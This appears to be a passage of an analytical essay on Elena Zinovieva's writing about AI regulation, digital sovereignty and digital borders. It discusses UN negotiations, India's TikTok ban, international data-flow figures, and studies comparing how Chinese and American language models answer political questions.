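The chapter on regulation reports that Russia, which is on the Westphalian side, opposes supranational bodies to supervise AI. Yet Zinovieva criticizes the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement that was still being planned when she wrote, partly because nobody would be able to check compliance. If states reject any authority above themselves, nobody will be able to check compliance with the rules that Russia proposes either.

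Tatiana Alekseeva and Marina Lebedeva, two of Zinovieva's colleagues at MGIMO, expect a different future. In the interview *Global politics in the context of digitalization* (2026), they predict that network relations will become dominant in the world, though the transition may be very painful. If they are right, an agreement among governments alone would leave out many of those who hold power.

Since then, Zinovieva has tied AI more closely to digital sovereignty. In 2026 she co-wrote a guide for university teachers, *Social and Humanitarian Education Facing the Challenges of Artificial Sociality*, and edited it with Andrey Baykov. Its chapter on ethics has a section on digital sovereignty and the political bias of AI. Pairing these topics extends the Russian concern about hostile content from foreign social networks to the answers of foreign chatbots.

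### Two objections

The first objection comes from a book that Zinovieva co-edited. In *Principle of the Sovereign Equality of States in the Digital Realm*, Rusinova (2023) looks for a way to turn sovereign equality into a rule for digital technology, and proposes a functional theory that focuses on what powers a state may exercise instead of where its "cyber boundaries" run. Several states can then have sovereignty over the same thing, such as data stored in one country about the citizens of another. But Rusinova notes that this approach concerns states' rights at home and abroad, and does not oblige them to avoid activities that may infringe on other states' sovereignty.

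This is a serious problem for Zinovieva because she wants sovereign equality to protect countries from one another. If the principle only confirms what each state may do, the states with the strongest cyber forces have the least to fear from it.

Her texts allow a reply. The Russian principles she lists in the 2023 report include duties of restraint. States should not use internet access to influence other countries, and should not restrict the internet's operation on their territory. A convention could turn these duties into law without deriving them from sovereignty.

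The reply works in theory, but Russia's conduct makes it less convincing. On the day of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and several EU countries. The EU, Britain and the United States attributed it to Russia. Zinovieva might call this political attribution. But there is no doubt about who carried out the invasion, and it violated the ban on the use of force, which she quotes a few months later as one of the principles of responsible behaviour online.

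Asmolov (2026), in *The rise of AI sovereignty*, objects to the idea of AI sovereignty. He analyses public statements by Putin and argues that the Russian government promotes the idea as a form of "reflexive control", a term from Soviet strategic thought for shaping an opponent's perceptions so that the opponent acts as desired. He finds three recurring themes in the statements: AI as a tool of power and domination, Western AI as a cultural threat, and AI as a guarantee of an efficient state. He thinks these themes push international debate towards security and survival and away from ethics and rights.

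Zinovieva's work clearly resembles the first two. Asmolov says that Russia applies the logic of nuclear competition to AI, and Zinovieva's introduction to the 2023 report begins by comparing digital technologies with nuclear technologies in the twentieth century. The section on biased AI in the teachers' guide is close to the theme of a cultural threat. American analysts also compare AI with nuclear weapons, so these similarities do not show that she is repeating a government message.

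Zinovieva could answer that dependence on foreign AI is real, whoever points it out. The chapter on regulation describes how companies in rich countries hold most of the data and computing power, while workers in poorer countries label data for low pay. Arevik Martirosyan, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, cites a 2025 report by the UN trade agency, UNCTAD, on the concentration of AI in a few multinational corporations. The term "sovereignty" is also used outside authoritarian states. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report for the Brookings Institution in Washington, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) discuss it as a balance between autonomy and interdependence.

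Asmolov accepts part of this, because he wants to separate legitimate concerns in the Global South from authoritarian influence. He makes a stronger case about what Moscow is trying to do than about whether it works. Putin's speeches are not evidence of why Brazil or France wants its own AI, which American dominance seems sufficient to explain.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The Open-Ended Working Group finished in July 2025, when its members agreed by consensus to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, starting in 2026. This ended the rivalry between the Russian-backed group and the Programme of Action. The new body keeps the consensus rule that Russia wanted, and it is permanent and does more practical work, as France wanted. It may discuss new binding obligations, but the convention that Zinovieva wants is no closer.

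Russia had more success with cybercrime. In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start work on a Russian-sponsored treaty, with the United States and EU countries voting against. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Russia and the EU signed, but the United States did not. It takes effect after 40 ratifications. The convention is the best evidence for Zinovieva's view that persistent diplomacy can produce binding law, although the text is much narrower than the Russian draft.

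Zinovieva had expected the Global Digital Compact to strengthen the leading Western technology companies. The General Assembly adopted it in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. Russia tried to add a paragraph on non-interference in domestic affairs to the pact, but the Assembly voted by 143 to 7 not to consider it. As she had feared, the compact is not binding, but it led to a UN scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both open to countries outside the Western alliances. The UN scheduled the dialogue's launch for July 2026 in Geneva. Abramova, who co-wrote the chapter on regulation, took part in a preparatory discussion there, according to the MGIMO AI Centre (2026), which she directs.

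American policy has moved away from what Zinovieva described. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, a position close to Russia's objection to supranational bodies. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced it was leaving the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom. The United States has therefore largely stopped acting as the norm entrepreneur in her article. It still promotes exports of American AI systems, which fits her claim about technological power better than her claim about rules.

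The EU has moved closer to Zinovieva's language of digital sovereignty. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and France and Germany held a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025. Much of the dependence that worries European governments is on American companies, so the Western side of the dispute she describes is less united than it looked in 2022.

Russia's preference for binding rules also has limits. In the 2023 report, Zinovieva names lethal autonomous weapons as an important subject for regulation. But Russia and the United States have both opposed a binding treaty in the long-running Geneva talks on these weapons, held under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

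## Whether digital sovereignty breaks up the internet

Many governments are already drawing digital borders while they argue about common rules. Zinovieva considers the effect on the internet in *The Formation of Digital Borders and Information Globalisation* (2022), an article in the Russian journal Polis. An English version, *Digital Geography and Digital Borders in the Era of Information Globalization*, came out in 2023 in the proceedings of a 2021 conference. She notes that the volume of data crossing national borders keeps growing, even as states mark off their own parts of the network and scholars write about a "Balkanised" internet or "splinternet". She argues that digital borders are real but do not end information globalisation.

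### Borders as social constructs

Zinovieva takes her approach from critical geography, a school that studies how people use maps, borders and other descriptions of space to gain or keep power. Critical geographers treat a border as a social construct that matters because people recognise it or are forced to. In her account, digital borders reflect the power relations between states and also give power to those who create and control them.

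In *Fragmentation of Political Space and the Dynamism of the Modern System of Borders* (2022), the Russian geographers Kolosov and Zotova describe bordering as a continuous process in which politics, cross-border contacts and the world economy keep changing what a border does and what it means to the public. This applies well to the internet, where a regulator can close a site overnight and reopen it a month later.

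Zinovieva analyses digital borders at two levels. At the discursive level, that of language and ideas, they reflect the securitisation of information and a shift in power towards several centres. At the ontological level, that of what actually exists, such as filters and data laws, they serve mainly to protect against threats. The distinction is useful because governments often announce borders that they cannot enforce. Russia, for example, tried to block Telegram in 2018 and failed.

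The abstract of the Polis article refers to "threats to information security", which in Russian usage include harmful content. The English version has "cybersecurity threats", which most English readers take to mean attacks on computers and networks. The change may only be a translator's choice, but it makes the borders sound more technical and less like censorship.

In the English version, Zinovieva also argues that borders at the discursive level do not imply the end of globalisation at the ontological level. This almost resolves the puzzle, because talk about borders can easily coexist with flows of data. But she also places actual protection at the ontological level, and a filter that stops foreign traffic reduces the flow.

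Another part of her article offers a better solution, which Degterev (2022) cites in *Value Sovereignty in the Era of Global Convergent Media* when dividing digital space into layers. Infrastructure and hardware are at the bottom, software and services are in the middle, and content is at the top. A country can close its borders in one layer and leave them open in another.

### India's ban on TikTok

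India, for example, banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, two weeks after a border clash with China in which 20 Indian soldiers died. TikTok had about 200 million users in India.

The government's language was an almost pure example of securitisation. It called the apps "prejudicial to sovereignty and integrity of India", treating even a video service known for dancing as a matter of national defence. The ban also showed China that India could hurt Chinese companies, regardless of the military balance in the Himalayas.

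At the ontological level, the ban stopped TikTok from collecting new data on Indians. But the government published no evidence that China had misused such data, and it left Chinese phones on sale, including those of Xiaomi, the largest seller of smartphones in India that year. The timing suggests that retaliation mattered at least as much as protection. Zinovieva's two levels help separate these motives but do not show which was stronger.

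Below the content layer, almost nothing changed. Indians still used international cables, internet addresses allocated through a registry in Australia, and phones running Google's Android. Within three months, Instagram and YouTube had launched short-video services in India. The country had swapped a Chinese platform for American ones, which supports Zinovieva's view that a border need not cut a country off. But the swap did little for India's digital independence, and Indian performers lost their audience on TikTok.

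India is not the only democracy that controls online content. South Korea blocks thousands of websites it considers culturally inappropriate, and Germany enforces strict rules on hate speech, according to a summary of *Borders in Cyberspace* (Hulvey and Simmons, 2025) by Indiana University's Hamilton Lugar School. The study examines three kinds of "cyberborder": removing content, blocking websites and controlling the routes that data take. It finds that states' efforts to control digital information are closely correlated with their "border orientation", roughly their commitment to controlling their borders in general.

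This fits Zinovieva's discursive level better than her ontological one. If digital borders were mainly a defence against cyber threats, they should depend on the threats a state faces, not on its general attitude to borders. But a correlation cannot show which explanation is right, since a country with hostile neighbours has reason to guard both its land and its networks.

### Why the borders stay open

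Zinovieva argues that digital borders are never completely sealed because they are social constructs, states want the benefits of a connected internet, and companies keep networks connected to make money.

The first argument is weak, because people can seal a border they have invented if they have the means and accept the drawbacks. The Berlin Wall was a social construct too, and for 28 years it stopped most people from crossing. North Korea gives most of its citizens no access to the global internet, only to a domestic network.

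The argument therefore depends on what states would lose, and Zinovieva is more convincing on this point. Few governments want to lose foreign customers, software and scientific contacts. Diskin (2026), in *The Dilemma of Security and Development in the Public Governance of Digital Platforms*, describes the same conflict between security, which leads states to block or slow down foreign platforms, and development, which needs the digital economy and innovation. A government can still decide that security is worth the loss, as Russia's recent mobile shutdowns show.

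The claim about companies is harder to reconcile with two articles that Zinovieva wrote around 2013. In *International Political Aspects of the Development of the Internet*, she writes that firms such as Yahoo and Google help authoritarian states restrict information. The firms block sites and hand over users' confidential data because they want a place in promising markets. In *The Impact of Internet Companies on World Politics*, she gives Western examples. Yahoo restricted what it showed French users after a legal case over the sale of Nazi items, and Google removed hate speech for users in Germany. Both companies could have refused, but they would have risked fines and losing a valuable market.

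The desire for profit both connects networks and helps to divide them. Zinovieva noted that governments with large markets have the most power over companies. A platform may ignore the same demands from a small country, or leave.

Her main example is Google in China. In early 2010 Google announced that it was withdrawing, partly because of censorship, the theft of its code and break-ins to the email accounts of human rights activists. Zinovieva thinks it left to protect its reputation for security, which was worth more than its position in a market led by the Chinese search engine Baidu. She writes that Google decided to return in 2012, officially to serve the Chinese public but really to promote Android, and concludes that commercial gain outweighed politics. But Google never reopened its Chinese search engine, and despite its commercial interest in the country, China had blocked Gmail and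 most of its other services by the end of 2014.

Kolotaev (2026), in *Digital Securitization*, treats platforms as autonomous actors in international politics, whereas Zinovieva had called them only indirect actors because they put business first. This matters for her theory because a platform that decides for itself which content is a threat creates divisions online as well as operating across borders.

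### What the data figures can show

Zinovieva is right that the volume of data is growing. TeleGeography, a research company that tracks undersea cables, put international internet capacity at 997 terabits per second in 2022 and 1,479 in 2024. Capacity grew by almost half in the two years after Russia and the West broke off much of their digital trade.

But totals like these cannot show whether the internet is dividing into blocs. If countries exchanged 80 units of data within blocs and 20 between blocs, and some years later exchanged 190 and 10, the total would have doubled, but traffic between blocs would have halved and its share would have fallen from 20 per cent to 5. UNCTAD, the UN agency whose statistics Zinovieva uses, warned in 2021 that the usual measure does not show the direction of flows or the nature of the data. It also found that traffic was concentrated on two routes, from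 North America to Europe and from North America to Asia.

The totals can also mislead because large platforms keep copies of popular videos on servers close to their users. A film from abroad may cross the border once and reach a million viewers. If the government then blocks the platform, cross-border traffic can increase, because people who use a VPN fetch the same film from another country each time they watch it.

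The volume of data also doesn't show how people use the internet. Mihelj and Jiménez-Martínez (2026), in *Bordering the digital*, collected interviews and diaries from 30 people in Britain, Brazil and Ukraine. They found that participants thought of the internet as placeless but used it in largely national ways. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the study suggests that digital borders can exist without any blocking.

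A lasting fall in traffic between rival blocs would be better evidence against Zinovieva, as would a group of countries adopting names and addresses that computers elsewhere could not recognise. The second has not happened. Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance whose other work she cites, argued in 2017 that "fragmentation" is the wrong word, because governments are trying to align control of the network with their borders while staying connected.

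There are signs that the United States and China are separating in infrastructure and law. Google and Facebook helped build a Pacific cable that was meant to reach Hong Kong, but in 2020 they dropped that connection after the US government objected, and used the sections to Taiwan and the Philippines. In April 2025, American rules took effect that restrict transfers of sensitive personal data to China, Russia and several other countries. Neither measure stops worldwide data traffic from growing. Zinovieva's claim that borders have not ended globalisation holds up so far, but growth in data traffic is poor evidence for it, and the claim is compatible with considerable separation between the United States and China.

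### How her view developed

Zinovieva already held both parts of this view around 2013. She wrote that the internet makes state borders more permeable, and that new "information borders" were being added to the geographical ones. She agreed with the American journalist Thomas Friedman that the internet drives globalisation, but added that it does not make the world uniform or end conflict, and that it creates new inequality between the information-rich and the information-poor.

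Her later texts differ in emphasis, and their publication dates are misleading. In the Polis article of 2022 and its English version, which dates from 2021, she argues that digital borders do not mean the end of information globalisation. *Cyberdiplomacy amid Sharpening Great-Power Competition* dates from late 2022 but appeared in 2024. Its abstract is much starker and overstates her argument, describing fragmentation as a "new reality" that has replaced information globalisation. In the text, she writes that fragmentation is not absolute, that many global supply chains remain connected and that cross-border data are increasing.

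The article adds that interdependence can itself cause confrontation. A country that relies on foreign chips or software gives the supplier a way to pressure it. According to the Polis article, such connections slow fragmentation, but this dependence also gives states a reason to pursue it.

About a year later, in their conclusion to *Digital Technology and AI in the Service of Diplomacy*, Zinovieva and Reinhardt wrote that the strengthening of digital sovereignty, "often" labelled fragmentation, appears irreversible. They say it "reformats" globalisation to suit the security and development of the "world majority", a Russian term for the non-Western countries, but does not end it. This is compatible with the Polis article, though "reformatting" is vague enough to cover almost any outcome short of complete isolation.

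Zinovieva's attitude to the states that build borders online changed more than her account of the facts. Around 2013 she called China, Myanmar and Pakistan authoritarian without qualification, but by late 2022 she was writing of "so-called authoritarian states". She had at first presented these borders partly as a problem of control and inequality, and later treated them mostly as a matter of sovereignty.

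### AI models with national answers

In the same report's chapter on AI regulation, Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova make a newer argument about fragmentation. They argue that generative AI can divide the internet because of how developers train it. A model first learns from a huge collection of text. People then rate its answers, and developers adjust it to produce more of the answers raters prefer. The authors believe this second stage depends on the world view of the country or region where it takes place.

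They give the example of Ernie, a chatbot that Baidu trained on China's "sovereign internet". They think Ernie and the American ChatGPT are very likely to give different answers about the causes of the US–China trade war. They also expect chatbots to compete with search engines and Wikipedia. If that happens, people in two countries could have access to the same websites but get different summaries of them.

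Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tested a similar idea in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. The Chinese models Ernie and DeepSeek refused to answer 32 per cent and 36 per cent of them, compared with less than 3 per cent for OpenAI's and Meta's models. The Chinese models were also more restrictive when the questions were in English.

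The results support the prediction that national models will differ, but suggest a different cause. If Chinese training data were the main reason, the difference should largely disappear in English. Government rules probably matter more, since China has required generated content to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. The models in the study are now old, and questions about Chinese politics would be expected to show the largest gap, so the figures are weak evidence of how much current models differ on other topics, such as climate policy.

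Different answers do not necessarily divide the internet, either. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download and change. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Russian businesses are also adopting Chinese models, so a Russian user may get Chinese answers with no barrier at the national border.

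In the report's section on digital diplomacy, Natalia Tsvetkova of St Petersburg State University describes a contest over which country's AI will become the most popular in the world and spread that country's political position. If one country won, people everywhere would get more similar answers, which is the opposite of fragmentation.

Restrictions on access divide users more directly. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models, although China was already a huge market for AI. OpenAI is an American company, the kind of business that Zinovieva expects to keep the internet connected.
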